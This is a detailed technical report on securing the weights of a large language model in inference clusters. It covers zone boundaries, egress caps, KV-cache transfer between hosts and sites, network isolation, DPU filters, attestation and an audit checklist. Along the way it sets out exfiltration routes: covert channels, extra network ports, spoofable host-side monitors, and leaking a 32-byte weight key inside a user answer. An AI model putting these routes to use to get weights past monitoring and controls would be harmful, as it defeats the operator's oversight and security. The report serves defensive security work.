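**One host** is the smallest zone to consider, and it passes the test only if the host runs both prefill and decode. In *Prefill-as-a-Service*, the main site's three prefill hosts handle the shorter half of the requests. The published distribution of prompt lengths implies that these requests average about 10,000 tokens, or about 360 MB of cache each. Each prefill host sends about 0.2 GB of cache per second, and a cap at twice that rate would let 1 TB out in about 40 minutes.

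**One rack** is the natural smallest zone when a shared accelerator network such as NVLink joins the rack's machines, because slowing that network would defeat its purpose. In the example, only RDMA connects the hosts, so a rack is just a group of hosts, assumed here to be four. Each rack would have to do its own prefill and decode, and keep old caches in its own hosts' memory.

**A serving cluster with its cache store** is the boundary that the procedure finds for the existing design.

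**A data hall** includes every cluster in the room. The calculation below assumes 100 clusters like the example, all joined by one fabric. A hall has practical advantages, since its outside connections pass through a wall, where people can count the cables, and any host inside can take over any job. But the cap has to allow for the text of all 100 clusters.

The table scales the sealed cluster's cap of 13.3 kB per second up or down as needed. The times are for an intruder who controls everything inside one zone and uses that zone's whole cap. The table excludes the link to the second site.

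| Boundary | Machines to trust | Links that cross | Feasible cap | Time for 1 TB | Cost to performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host, phases on separate hosts | 1 | Fabric, answers | 0.4 GB/s for a prefill host | 40 min | Little |
| One host, both phases together | 1 | Answers | 1.7 kB/s | 19 years | Loses the benefits of the split |
| One rack of four hosts | 4 | Answers | 6.7 kB/s | 4.8 years | Less flexible, old caches harder to share |
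| Cluster with cache store | 9 | Answers | 13.3 kB/s | 2.4 years | None |
| Data hall | 900, plus other equipment | Answers, plus the hall's storage and management links | 1.3 MB/s | 9 days | None |

These caps are generous, because the main site would handle fewer requests without the second site's help.

The hardware limits bursts of traffic here, so smaller zones do not need more headroom, even though the traffic of a few users varies more than that of many. According to the throughput model in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, the five decode hosts can complete at most 3.91 requests per second, which is about 8 kB of text per second, or 1.6 kB per host. A cap of 1.7 kB per second per host would therefore not cut off any answers at the paper's decoding speed of 40 tokens per second for each user.

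The eight one-host caps add up to the cluster's single cap, so an intruder who takes over all eight zones can send data out just as fast as one who takes over the whole cluster. An intruder who gets into only some of the zones is slower. As long as every cap works, smaller zones protect the weights at least as well as larger ones, so the choice of zone size depends on the drawbacks of smaller zones.

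### The price of keeping both phases on one host

Software that runs both phases on the same GPUs usually uses *chunked prefill*. It splits a long prompt into pieces and processes each piece together with the next tokens of the answers in progress, so no answer has to wait for the whole prompt. Larger pieces use the GPUs more efficiently but make each step longer. *RAPID-Serve*, a paper by AMD researchers (Masood, Gaur and Jayasena, 2026), reports that in tests, pieces of 1,024 tokens gave 20% more throughput on average than pieces of 512, but the wait between tokens was 30% longer.

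The benefit of splitting the phases depends heavily on the workload. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2025) simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in *Beyond the Buzz*, comparing total throughput with the speed at which each user receives tokens. Splitting helped most with models of more than about 10 billion parameters and with prompts much longer than the answers, but helped little with small models or with traffic dominated by long answers.

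Larger models benefit more from splitting prefill from decode because they run on more GPUs, which leaves more ways to divide the work, and the best division for prefill is often poor for decode. Mitra and colleagues work for NVIDIA, which sells the networks that splitting requires. They used a proprietary simulator and published mostly normalised results, so the paper is a better guide to when splitting helps than to how much it helps. They also assumed that the cache transfer overlaps fully with prefill, which makes splitting look better.

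NVIDIA's communication guide for Dynamo reports gains measured on Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 requests at a time and 50-token answers.

| Prompt length | Gain in output throughput from splitting | Reduction in wait between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | About 0% | 7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 3% | 11% |
| 4,000 tokens | 14% | 18% |
| 8,000 tokens | 22% | 41% |

The guide recommends keeping the phases together for prompts under 2,000 tokens. It doesn't say how many GPUs each setup used, so extra hardware may account for some of the gains. The 22% gain for a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters doesn't necessarily contradict the simulations, since a prompt 160 times as long as the answer is an extreme case.

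*RAPID-Serve* tries to get the benefits of the split without moving any cache. It runs prefill and decode simultaneously, as separate processes on the same GPUs. Both use one copy of the weights and one KV cache, so when prefill finishes, the prefill process only has to notify the decode process. The two can share a chip because decode doesn't need all of its compute units. In a test of one matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 70B, decode ran about as fast with 40 to 50% of the units as with all of them. When the load is light, both processes can use every unit. When it is heavy, the software reserves just enough units for decode to keep answers on schedule and gives prefill the rest.

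Masood and colleagues tested *RAPID-Serve* on one server with eight AMD MI300X GPUs, using prompts that averaged 2,000, 8,000 or 20,000 tokens depending on the dataset. On average, its throughput was 1.7 times that of chunked prefill and 1.5 times that of a split with four GPUs for each phase. In the slowest 5% of cases, however, the split's wait between tokens was half as long as *RAPID-Serve*'s, which the researchers attribute partly to the split's lower throughput.

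They also found that transferring the cache on that server reduced throughput by a factor of 1.4 and made the wait for the first token 1.9 times as long. The split wasted memory too, because a prefill GPU's cache memory empties after each transfer while the decode GPUs fill up. With equal numbers of GPUs for each phase, up to half the memory can go unused.

This result doesn't show that large services should abandon the split. The test used only eight GPUs, which leave few ways to balance the phases, and it fixed the ratio at one to one. Mitra and colleagues found that the best ratio varies widely with the model and the required speed, and that a fixed ratio performs badly outside its range. The comparison with the split also covered only one 70-billion-parameter model.

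A one-host zone has another drawback for users who need fast answers. In the simulations, the best configurations for Llama-3.1-70B spread each layer over 2 GPUs when speed mattered least and over 64 when it mattered most. An eight-GPU host can't spread a layer over 64 GPUs. It also can't hold a model that is too large for its memory, and the model in the example might be.

For a model that fits on one host and gets short prompts, limiting the zone to that host sacrifices little or no performance and greatly reduces the number of machines to trust. The model in the example has a trillion parameters, and its prompts are 26 times as long as its answers. Splitting the work across hosts did better in the simulations under those conditions, so the operator would need to test a system like *RAPID-Serve* on the real workload before giving up the split.

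### Keeping cache transfers inside a rack

A rack boundary allows the split between prefill and decode but requires each request to stay in one rack. NVIDIA's *Topology-Aware KV Transfer* describes an experimental Dynamo feature that lets the router choose a decode worker in the same rack or zone as the prefill worker. ("Zone" here means a part of a cloud or data centre, not the weight-holding zone.) The operator can make this a preference or a requirement. If it is a requirement, the router rejects a request when it can't determine which decode workers qualify. The cluster administrator defines the groups, and NVIDIA's *Topology Aware Scheduling* lists data centres, blocks, racks and single hosts as common choices.

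NVIDIA designed the feature to avoid slow transfers, and it doesn't stop an intruder. The router only chooses where uncompromised workers send the cache, so a compromised host can still use any link it has. The security benefit comes from removing the high-bandwidth links between racks, which the operator can do once it no longer needs them.

Confining the cache to a single host is harder in some systems. When prefill and decode run in separate containers, as they usually do in Kubernetes, NVIDIA says they can't exchange the cache over NVLink and have to use RDMA, even within one server. RDMA doesn't work reliably within a host on Amazon's network, so the guide requires the two phases to run on different hosts.

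Figures from *Prefill-as-a-Service* allow a rough estimate of how small groups affect throughput. In its comparison with an all-H20 cluster, nine prefill hosts handle 2.11 requests per second and three decode hosts handle 2.35. One host can therefore prefill about 0.23 prompts or decode about 0.78 answers per second. Working alone, the main site would do best with six prefill hosts and two decode hosts, which would handle 1.4 requests per second.

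Two racks with three prefill hosts and one decode host each would achieve the same total. Four groups of two hosts would handle 0.94 requests per second, a third less, because each group would need one host for each phase and the decode host would be idle most of the time. The loss comes from having to assign whole hosts, so it depends on how well the group size fits the workload. A change in prompt length could unbalance the four-host racks too. A failure would also do more harm, since a rack that lost one of its three prefill hosts couldn't use one from the other rack.

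Separate racks also make it harder to reuse old caches. A user's next message has to go back to the rack that holds the cache, even if that rack is busy, and each rack needs its own copy of common instructions.

Larger accelerator networks make the rack boundary more attractive. Mitra and colleagues found that larger NVLink domains consistently improved the performance of split serving, so operators have a reason to buy them apart from security. If 72 GPUs in one rack can run both phases of a model, the rack is a complete serving cluster and the boundary has little effect on performance. DeepSeek's decode group of 18 hosts and 144 GPUs would still need more than one such rack.

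### Coarse boundaries and small ones

A boundary could in principle run through a host, with the weights in one protected program and everything else outside it. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) argue in *IOValve* against drawing the boundary this finely. They wanted to protect customers' data in a rented cloud, but the problem is similar because they assume that the software handling the secret may be hostile.

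Their argument starts with the amount of software needed to run a large model, which includes an operating system, GPU drivers, communication libraries and machine-learning frameworks. Many of these change quickly and come from different suppliers, so nobody can realistically establish that all of the software is trustworthy. The alternative is to let it run but control what comes out.

Control is difficult when the guard runs on the same machine as the software it guards. Programs on one processor share caches, memory and other hardware, and a hostile program can signal to another by making these slower or faster. Such *covert channels* bypass any limit on ordinary messages. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have tried for decades to eliminate them and keep finding more. Even a covert channel as slow as 13.3 kB per second would double the rate at which data can leave the sealed cluster.

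They therefore put the boundary around entire physical hosts, each connected to the outside by a single network cable. The guard runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. The DPU collects data from the host, encrypts it, and sends fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, filling them with dummy data when there is nothing to send. It communicates only with hosts on a list that the owner sets at the start. The researchers wrote about 2,200 lines of code for this, excluding a small adapter for existing software, though the DPU also runs Linux.

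The separation matters because a program on the host could otherwise signal to an observer on the network by changing how long messages take. In a test on an ordinary host, a program that deliberately overloaded the memory raised the delay of network messages by 44%, from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. With the messages in the DPU's own memory, the delay barely changed, from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

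The system increased the time needed to fine-tune Llama 3 models by 2.1 to 4.1% and reduced the peak throughput of batch inference by 1.4%. These slowdowns would probably be larger on a modern serving cluster. The test used two hosts, each with one old P40 GPU, and a 100-gigabit link. Slow chips spend most of their time computing, which hides network delays. The network itself lost 17 to 39% of its throughput. The researchers also consider the system less suitable for chatbots, because the lengths of prompts and answers are hard to predict and fixed-size messages waste a lot of capacity.

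*IOValve* supports treating a whole host as the smallest possible zone. A cache service or router that runs on the same machine as the weights is therefore inside the zone, regardless of its software settings. The argument doesn't favour a hall over a cluster, since the boundaries of both run along physical cables. Lee and colleagues also rejected a shared guard at the top of each rack, partly because the provider would operate it in a rented cloud. That concern wouldn't apply to a developer that owns its racks.

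If a zone includes at least one whole host, there are good reasons to keep it small. A one-host zone needs no RDMA connections to other hosts and no shared cache store, so the operator has less software to secure. The zone also has fewer cables and ports to inspect. If each machine has a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed outside connection, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one is 59% for the hall and 0.9% for the cluster.

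A breach of a small zone also affects fewer users, but it exposes just as much of the model, because every zone that can answer a request holds a complete copy of the weights. More zones mean more gateways to set up and maintain, and a mistake in any one of them is enough to leak the model. This is a reason to use the same gateway design everywhere.

For the example, the cluster with its cache store is the best starting point. It requires no change to how the service runs, and a theft would take 2.4 years, which leaves room for some error in the calculation. Moving to two rack zones would double that time, and the estimates above suggest that the drawbacks would be small if traffic is steady. The hall is a poor choice for the main boundary because it leaves only nine days to notice and stop a theft. It can still serve as a second barrier around clusters that have their own caps.

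### Cache stores, routers and spare hosts

**Cache stores** belong inside the zone if they exchange cache with GPU hosts. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* they are already inside, because the pool for old caches uses the memory and disks of the cluster's own machines. A separate store shared by several clusters joins them into one zone, with a cap large enough for all their text. If other customers also use the store, their machines end up inside the zone as well. An operator who wants cluster-sized zones therefore has to give each cluster its own store.

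Some stores move inactive caches to general storage, which creates another wide link. The operator can either bring that storage inside the zone or delete the inactive caches and recompute them when a user returns. Deleting them is usually better for security but requires extra prefill time.

**Routers** can stay outside the zone, but only if what they receive is limited. The cache doesn't pass through them, and a router without a connection to the fabric can't fetch the cache or the weights, even if it has their addresses and keys.

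The control messages can still add up to more data than the text. Dynamo's workers can report which cache blocks they hold, so the router can send each prompt to a host that already has part of that prompt's cache. If a block covers 64 tokens and its identifier takes eight bytes, reporting every new block in the example would take about 11 kB per second, compared with 6.6 kB for the answers. An operator has to count these reports towards the cap, put the part of the router that uses them inside the zone, or turn them off, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow* allows. A router outside the zone could instead keep its own record of which prompts it has sent to each host. The same applies to the manager in *Prefill-as-a-Service* that tracks caches across all clusters.

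A router outside the zone also shouldn't be able to add machines to it. In Dynamo, a separate planner sends commands to workers to scale the service up or down. If an intruder could use such commands to connect a new host, the zone would grow without the operator's approval. Hosts should accept bulk transfers only from a fixed list of peers, as in *IOValve*, and changes to that list should require approval from someone who doesn't run the router.

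**Spare hosts** that only switch between prefill and decode don't change the boundary, because both roles need the weights. The scheduler in *Prefill-as-a-Service* moves hosts between these roles as traffic changes. An idle spare with the weights already loaded is also inside the boundary.

The harder case is a host that serves users during the day and does other work at night, such as experiments by researchers with internet access. It may still have weights in memory or on its disks when it leaves the zone. An intruder could also have copied the weights there and waited for the host to move. The host should count as part of the zone from the moment it connects to the fabric until the operator has disconnected it and erased its memory and disks. *IOValve* provides part of this process, since its DPU can restart the host and reinstall the operating system without relying on the host's own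 software. Reinstalling doesn't necessarily erase every disk, so the operator needs to erase the disks separately.

The simplest rule is to keep spare hosts permanently inside the zone. At the main site, one idle spare would increase the number of GPU hosts by an eighth. An operator who finds that too expensive can lend hosts out, but each time a host returns, the operator has to erase it, check it and reload the weights.

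## What keeps the fast network from having another way out?

The sealed cluster has a single exit only because the fabric joining its nine machines connects to nothing else. AI servers usually have several other network ports, and each one is a possible exit until the operator has checked what it connects to.

### Four networks in one rack design

NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* sets out the networks for clusters of two, four or eight GB300 NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 18 servers, known as trays, with four GPUs each. Besides NVLink, the design has three Ethernet networks:

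- The *compute network* is the back-end fabric. It carries RDMA traffic between GPUs.
- The *converged network* is the front-end network. Storage, support servers and the link to the rest of the company all connect to it. The support servers install software on the trays and monitor them.
- The *management network* reaches a small separate processor in each server, which lets administrators control the machine even when its operating system is down.

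Most of the equipment sits on more than one of these networks.

| Equipment | NVLink | Compute network | Converged network | Management network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray with four GPUs | 900 GB/s per GPU | 3,200 Gbps | 800 Gbps | Three 1 Gbps ports |
| Support server | No | No | Up to 800 Gbps | Yes |
| Storage | No | No | Yes | Optional |
| Compute switch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Converged switch | No | No | Yes | Yes |

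In the four-rack and eight-rack versions, the compute network has its own switches and no link to the outside. But every tray connects to all four networks, so software on any tray can take data from the fabric and send it out through the converged ports. At 800 gigabits per second, sending 1 TB takes ten seconds. Even the two-rack version has links to the company's network that total at least 3.6 terabits per second, enough to send 1 TB in just over two seconds.

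The management network is slower than the fast network, but it could still carry a lot of data out. Each rack connects to it through 54 1-gigabit ports, which together could carry 1 TB in about two and a half minutes, and the switches behind them have faster links to the company's core network. The small processors behind these ports would probably slow an intruder down, but an egress cap has to cover this network too.

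### A fabric with no uplink

The strongest protection is a zone with its own switches, where every port on every machine leads only to another machine in the zone or to the capped gateway. This works even if an intruder controls all the software inside, because software can't add a cable. The operator still has to trust the people who can enter the room and whoever controls the gateway.

To meet this standard, NVIDIA's design would have to give the zone its own converged switches, storage and support servers. Administrators would have to work from inside the zone or through a capped link.

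The arrangement fails when someone adds a connection, perhaps to diagnose a fault or speed up a migration. NVIDIA deliberately leaves some switch ports unused, with room for a third rack on equipment that serves two, so a technician who needs a port will usually find one.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes complete facilities built on this principle. They would use strict partitions and *data diodes*, links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND says operators could build them now with proven technology. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most services, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

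An inward-pointing diode could bring prompts and software into the zone without creating an exit. But the answers still have to leave, and an outward-pointing diode controls the direction of the data but not the amount, so the operator would still need an egress cap.

Even without a cable, a compromised machine might signal to a hidden receiver through sound, radio waves or its power consumption. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that an isolated network can tolerate some of this leakage. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a 70-billion-parameter model with one byte per parameter would take more than three years, and leaking the example's 1 TB would take about 50 years. A leak at that rate would add only about 5% to the sealed cluster's cap.

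### Partitions on shared switches

Separate switches are expensive, so operators often run several networks over shared switches. A *virtual network* (VLAN) is a group of switch ports, and the switch keeps each group's traffic within that group. Machines in different groups can't communicate directly, even when plugged into the same switch.

NVIDIA uses VLANs in all three sizes of its design. In the larger two, the VLANs separate storage, company and support traffic on the converged switches. In the two-rack version, NVIDIA merges the compute and converged switches to save money, so the VLANs also separate the compute network from everything else. The compute network shares hardware with the links to the company's network, and a mistake in a switch's settings could connect them.

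VLANs stop an intruder who controls a GPU host but not the switches, so the operator has to trust the switches' software, everyone who can change the switches' settings, and the management network those people use. An intruder who reaches the management network may be able to change the VLANs without access to a GPU host.

Ordinary errors are probably a more common cause of failure. According to Netris (2026), which sells software for automating networks, many tools configure isolation in the servers' network cards but leave operators to manage the switches by hand or write their own automation. A host can then look isolated in one system but still be connected in the other.

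A VLAN also doesn't limit how much data the machines on it can send each other. If a GPU host and a logging server share a VLAN for a legitimate reason, the host can send weights to the logging server as fast as the link allows.

### Filters on network cards

An operator could instead inspect traffic with a firewall. The network company Cisco argues that sending an AI cluster's traffic through a central firewall adds delay and creates a bottleneck. Cisco sells an alternative that runs the firewall on a DPU in each server, at up to 400 gigabits per second. Its objection to a central firewall matters much less at the edge of the weight-holding zone, where the link carries only text.

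A DPU has its own processor, so an intruder who controls the host doesn't automatically control the filter. A DPU can also cap bandwidth. MIRI reports that in 2026 Amodo, which builds prototype hardware for checking how AI chips are used, demonstrated using DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays. MIRI's own monitor ran on the hosts it measured, and MIRI's researchers call that version "trivially spoofable".

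For weight security, such a limit belongs only on the ports that lead out of the zone.

In the GB300 design, each tray has one DPU for the converged network and four simpler cards for the compute network. The DPU therefore controls only a fifth of the tray's Ethernet bandwidth. Software on the host normally configures the other cards, so an intruder on the host may be able to change their settings.

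In January 2026, NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra, which changes this arrangement in its next generation of racks. The DPU connects directly to each fabric card and sets rules that the card enforces in hardware. The host can still move data through the cards but can't see or change their configuration. NVIDIA says this gives the DPU control of all network traffic to and from a server for the first time and prevents intruders from spreading. The rules don't apply to NVLink, which bypasses the cards.

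Astra also concentrates trust, because one DPU now controls both the front-end network and the fabric. Administrators set its rules through its management port, so an intruder who takes over that port or the system behind it could open both networks.

The software on the DPU needs similar care. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes one service that turns the DPU into a router and another, Argus, that reads parts of the host's memory to detect threats. According to Lockwood's *vera bluefield 4 stx*, Argus reports what it finds to an external security platform. Host memory can contain weights, for example when new instances copy the model from it, so a DPU that can read that memory and has a connection to the outside is a possible exit. The operator should therefore treat the DPU as part of the zone and cap the link that carries its reports.

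### Keys to registered memory

RDMA's remote keys can slow an intruder who has taken over a cache node and wants the weights from a GPU host, but they don't stop an intruder on the GPU host itself, who can register the memory holding the weights for remote access.

The operator has to trust the host that issues the keys, the network cards that check them, and every machine that learns them.

Published attacks on RDMA have exploited predictable keys and network cards that didn't properly verify who sent a packet. Random keys address the first weakness, and encryption that also authenticates each packet addresses the second. Registering small regions of memory for short periods limits the damage if a key leaks. These protections depend on the cluster's cards, their firmware and the serving software, so the operator has to check each of them.

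Registering memory takes time, so transfer systems typically register large regions once and reuse them, as SGLang does with the weights. Remote keys are therefore a useful obstacle inside the zone, but the calculation of how fast weights can leave should not rely on them.

### Encrypted links

Encryption protects data from someone who attaches a device to a cable or controls a switch along the way. It doesn't stop the machines at either end from misusing the data, because they hold the keys.

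The operator has to trust both endpoints and the system that gives them their keys. Encryption fails if an intruder controls an endpoint, if a key leaks, or if some traffic travels unencrypted.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) shows how easily a gap can arise. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and the paper describes how to run a model in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. The TEE has to include the GPU, and the paper gives two ways to achieve this:

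- The GPU supports TEEs itself, as NVIDIA's H100 does. Data reaches it encrypted, and only the GPU's own protected memory holds the readable version.
- The host reserves an ordinary GPU for the protected program. Data then travels from the processor to the GPU unencrypted, and the paper warns that this approach "is not airtight".

Both cover a single host and its GPUs. The paper explicitly excludes the security of links between accelerators, such as NVLink and the RDMA network InfiniBand. A GPU that supports TEEs may therefore still send unencrypted traffic to other GPUs. An operator needs to check NVLink, RDMA and storage separately, for the exact chips and settings in use.

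A tap on a cable can also help the defender. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a device that copies everything crossing a link and computes a hash of it. The hashes take up little space, and an auditor could later use them to check whether a claimed transfer matches what crossed the link. The designers must decide whether to hash whole packets, only their contents, or complete messages reassembled from many packets. If the traffic is encrypted, the auditor would also need the keys or the exact encrypted data.

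Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists manufacturing secure taps with enough bandwidth as an open question and suggests a first demonstration on inference alone.

### Attestation

*Attestation* lets a machine prove which software it started with. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use it to decide which machines can decrypt the weights:

1. While the machine starts, its hardware computes hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the serving program.
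2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, and the hardware signs a document that contains the hashes and the public key.
3. A key management system checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the system encrypts the key to the weights so that only this program can read it, and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

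This stops an intruder from adding their own machine or replacing the serving software with a version that copies weights. The operator has to trust the hardware maker's signing keys, the people who reviewed the software, the computers that built it, and anyone who can edit the approved list. The paper gives the example of an intruder who takes over a cloud administrator's account and, with one simple change, grants themselves the right to decrypt the model.

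Attestation provides little information about what happens afterwards. If the serving program has a bug in the code that reads prompts, an attacker could run their own code inside the TEE, and the signed document would still look correct. According to the paper, the program inside the TEE must not send the weights out, but its developers have to ensure that. The TEE doesn't limit how much data the program sends, so attestation can't replace the egress cap.

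Old software is another risk. If the operator fixes a bug but leaves the previous version on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation and exploit the bug. The paper recommends removing a version's approval when it is retired, and taking extra care if it had a security flaw.

In the paper's design, a machine needs the key management system because it loads encrypted weights from storage. But in modern serving, a new worker can also copy ready-to-use weights from another host's GPU memory in seconds. It then doesn't need the key, so its software goes unchecked unless the other host checks it. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key management system offline except when a service needs it. Copying between hosts would also bypass this control.

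A cache node has no reason to request the key either. To control which machines join the zone, the operator has to require every machine, whatever its role, to pass attestation before it connects to the fabric.

### A 32-byte way out

Encrypted weights create a problem for the egress cap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the operator can keep the encrypted file in less secure storage, such as a cloud service, because nobody can read it without the key. But with AES-256, a standard encryption method, the key is only 32 bytes.

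An intruder who gets that key inside the zone and can download the encrypted file outside doesn't need to send out 1 TB. Through the sealed cluster's cap of 13.3 kB per second, the key would leave in

$$\frac{32 \ \text{bytes}}{13{,}300 \ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 2.4 \ \text{milliseconds}.$$

The key to an encrypted copy of the weights would also fit into a single answer to a user. The 2.4-year calculation assumes that no copy exists outside the zone, and that assumption fails if an encrypted copy is outside and its key can get out.

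In one of the paper's designs, only the GPU handles the key, so an intruder would have to break into the GPU's protected environment and not just the host. Keeping every encrypted copy inside the zone too is more reliable. If the operator needs a backup elsewhere, the backup's key should never be on a machine that answers users.

Encrypted links have a milder version of the same weakness. Someone who recorded the encrypted traffic while one host copied the weights to another would need only the session key to read the weights. This attack requires both a physical tap and control of a host, but it is still a reason to guard the cables of encrypted links.

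### How isolation weakens in practice

Operators can weaken all of these measures for practical reasons. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Transfer*, a guide for its Dynamo serving software, says that containers using Amazon's version of RDMA currently have to run in *privileged mode*. A container normally limits what a program can do to the rest of the machine, and privileged mode removes most of those limits. An intruder who breaks into the serving program can then probably take over the host and use its other network ports. A filter on the host would offer little protection, but one on a switch or a separately controlled card could still work.

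The guide also describes a set-up in which containers use networking software directly from the host's disk, so that the software stays compatible with the host's driver. This adds another connection between the container and the host it is supposed to be isolated from.

Sharing the fabric with storage, as in NVIDIA's CMX, or with training is a second risk, because each adds machines with their own administrators and outside connections. Training also brings researchers' code, datasets and monitoring tools, which change far more often than a serving system does.

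Cost encourages this sharing. In a related design for servers with eight B300 GPUs, NVIDIA says that a cluster used only for inference may not need a compute network, because one GPU can hold a model of about 120 billion parameters and spreading a model over more GPUs lowers the performance of each. The main drawback it gives of leaving out the network is that the cluster couldn't also be used for training. An operator who pays for a compute network is therefore likely to want to use it for both training and inference.

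Leaving out the compute network doesn't necessarily make the weights safer. A trillion-parameter model needs several GPUs, and its operator may later want to split prefill from decode. NVIDIA warns that adding a compute network afterwards could require significant downtime. It would be easier to send the KV cache over the converged network, which the same design uses for internet access.

### What to check in an audit

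An audit should start with the physical ports and continue to the settings, because the plans for a network may not match what people have built. These signs suggest that the fabric may have another way out:

- A machine has a connected port that isn't on the list of links, including ports for management and for the DPU. A GB300 tray should have four cards on the compute network, two converged ports and three management ports.
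- Only VLANs separate the compute network from links to the company or the internet.
- Unused switch ports are active, so anyone who plugs in a cable gets a connection.
- The same people or accounts can change the serving software, the switches and the rules on the network cards.
- Serving containers run in privileged mode or use files from the host.
- Storage, training or another customer's machines share the fabric with hosts that hold weights.
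- Security and monitoring tools send data out of the zone without a cap.
- An encrypted copy of the weights exists outside the zone, and machines inside can obtain its key.
- The list of approved software includes versions that the operator no longer uses.
- A new host can copy weights from another without first proving what software it runs.
- The byte counts come from software on the hosts, or leave out some of the networks. MIRI acknowledges that its prototype watched only the links its tests used, and that a complete monitor would include every network card and management network.

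The auditor should also test the isolation directly. They can run a harmless program on a GPU host that tries to reach outside addresses through every port, and use a test file to check whether the cap applies where the operator expects. Such tests can find an open path but can't prove that none exists, so the operator should repeat them after every change to the cables, switches or serving software.

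## What if the KV cache has to cross between sites or vendors?

The sealed cluster has nine machines in one building, and its calculations left out the example's second site. Including that site means KV cache has to cross a link that leaves the building. Some new services also pass the cache between chips from different makers, which keeps the data in the building but brings another company's hardware and software into the zone.

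### The two-site case study

Chips suited to prefill and chips suited to decode are often in different data centres, because installing several types in one facility is hard. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes connecting such sites over ordinary Ethernet. In its case study, one site's 32 H200 GPUs do only prefill, while the main site does the rest of the prefill and all the decoding. The link between the sites has a capacity of about 100 Gbps and runs over a *virtual private cloud*, a private network that a cloud provider defines in software.

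Short prompts don't make good use of the faster chips, so a router sends only prompts with more than 19,400 uncached tokens to the H200s, which stream the cache to the main site while still computing it. About half of all requests exceed this threshold, and these average 44,000 tokens. Their caches produce an average of 13 Gbps of traffic, or 13% of the link's capacity.

The two sites together handle 54% more requests per second than a single cluster of 96 H20s, and 32% more than a version that sends every prompt to the H200s. The average wait for the first token falls from 4.44 to 2.22 seconds. But H200s cost more than H20s, and at equal cost the gain in throughput is only about 15%. The throughput gains and the 13 Gbps, like the cluster's request rate, come from a model based on measured timings. The 13 Gbps is also an average, so it doesn't show how high the traffic rises in a burst.

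Raising the threshold would hardly reduce the traffic. This model's KV throughput, the rate at which a busy host produces cache, falls only from 3.61 Gbps for 1K-token prompts to 2.62 Gbps for 128K-token prompts. Four busy hosts therefore send between 10 and 15 Gbps at any prompt length in that range.

The paper also projects that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would send out about 1.8 terabits per second, which it describes as well within the capacity of links between data centres. That figure seems to be for another model, Ring-2.5-1T, with 128K-token prompts, since 1,250 instances at 1.46 Gbps each add up to 1.8 terabits per second. At the case study's rate per host, the total would be about 4 terabits per second. Even at the lower rate, the links would carry 1 TB between buildings every 4.4 seconds in normal operation.

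At the case study's average traffic, the weights would cross the link in ten minutes, as calculated earlier. If the zone's boundary ran between the two sites, data could leave over this link at almost a million times the sealed cluster's cap of 13.3 kB per second. The link also passes through other companies' equipment, where someone could record the traffic without the operator noticing.

### Prefill and decode on different makers' chips

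In March 2026, Amazon and the chip company Cerebras announced a service that runs prefill on Amazon's Trainium chips and decode on Cerebras's CS-3 systems. Each CS-3 has a wafer-sized processor with very fast on-chip memory. According to Amazon's *AWS and Cerebras collaboration aims to set a new standard*, both kinds of machine are in Amazon's data centres, and the cache crosses between them over EFA. The service was due within a couple of months. Cerebras expected the split to provide five times as much capacity for high-speed inference.

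By November, Cerebras had a similar split in production on its own cloud, with AMD GPUs for prefill. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3 systems alone. The company measured this itself, during one afternoon on one service. The service ran GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, so they did not need protection from theft. The post lists Amazon as a partner with early access.

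In December, NVIDIA announced another combination, which uses its GB300 racks for prefill and CS-3 systems for decode. Amazon has also developed a decode chip to pair with Trainium3. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports that this pair generates up to 2,200 tokens per second with one of Amazon's models, compared with more than 400 on Trainium3 alone, and that Amazon offers the pair as a limited preview.

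None of these announcements describes sending cache between buildings. NVIDIA describes "a single interconnected cluster", and Talpade describes partners placing both kinds of machine together on one network. Both kinds can therefore be in one zone, like the prefill and decode hosts of the sealed cluster.

A second vendor adds to what the operator must trust. For attestation, the operator has to rely on signing keys from two hardware makers and approve software from both. Cerebras supplies the decode software and the program that moves the cache, even to partners who run everything else themselves. In the Amazon service, the model developer also relies on Amazon's Nitro system to isolate the machines, so Amazon largely determines where the boundary is.

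NVIDIA advertises that operators can move GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes, which creates another risk. GPUs that switch to other work need the same erasure as any spare host that leaves the zone.

### One zone in two buildings

If the operator controls both sites, it can put them in one zone. The second site's four hosts then connect to the outside only through a gateway, a separate device that encrypts all traffic and exchanges it only with a matching gateway at the main site. Answers leave through the main site's capped exit, so stealing the weights would still take 2.4 years.

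The gateways have to enforce this restriction themselves. In a virtual private cloud, someone who takes over the administrator's account may be able to connect another network by changing a few settings. That change does not open another route out of the second site if its only outgoing cable runs through the gateway and the gateway accepts no other destination.

It also matters which machines hold the encryption keys. If the GPU hosts encrypt the cache themselves, an intruder on one host could send the weights in place of cache while an accomplice records the encrypted traffic on the line. The intruder could leak the short session key in an answer to a user, which would let the accomplice decrypt the recording. This attack fails if the gateways do the encryption and the hosts can't read the gateways' keys. The hosts can still add their own layer of encryption underneath.

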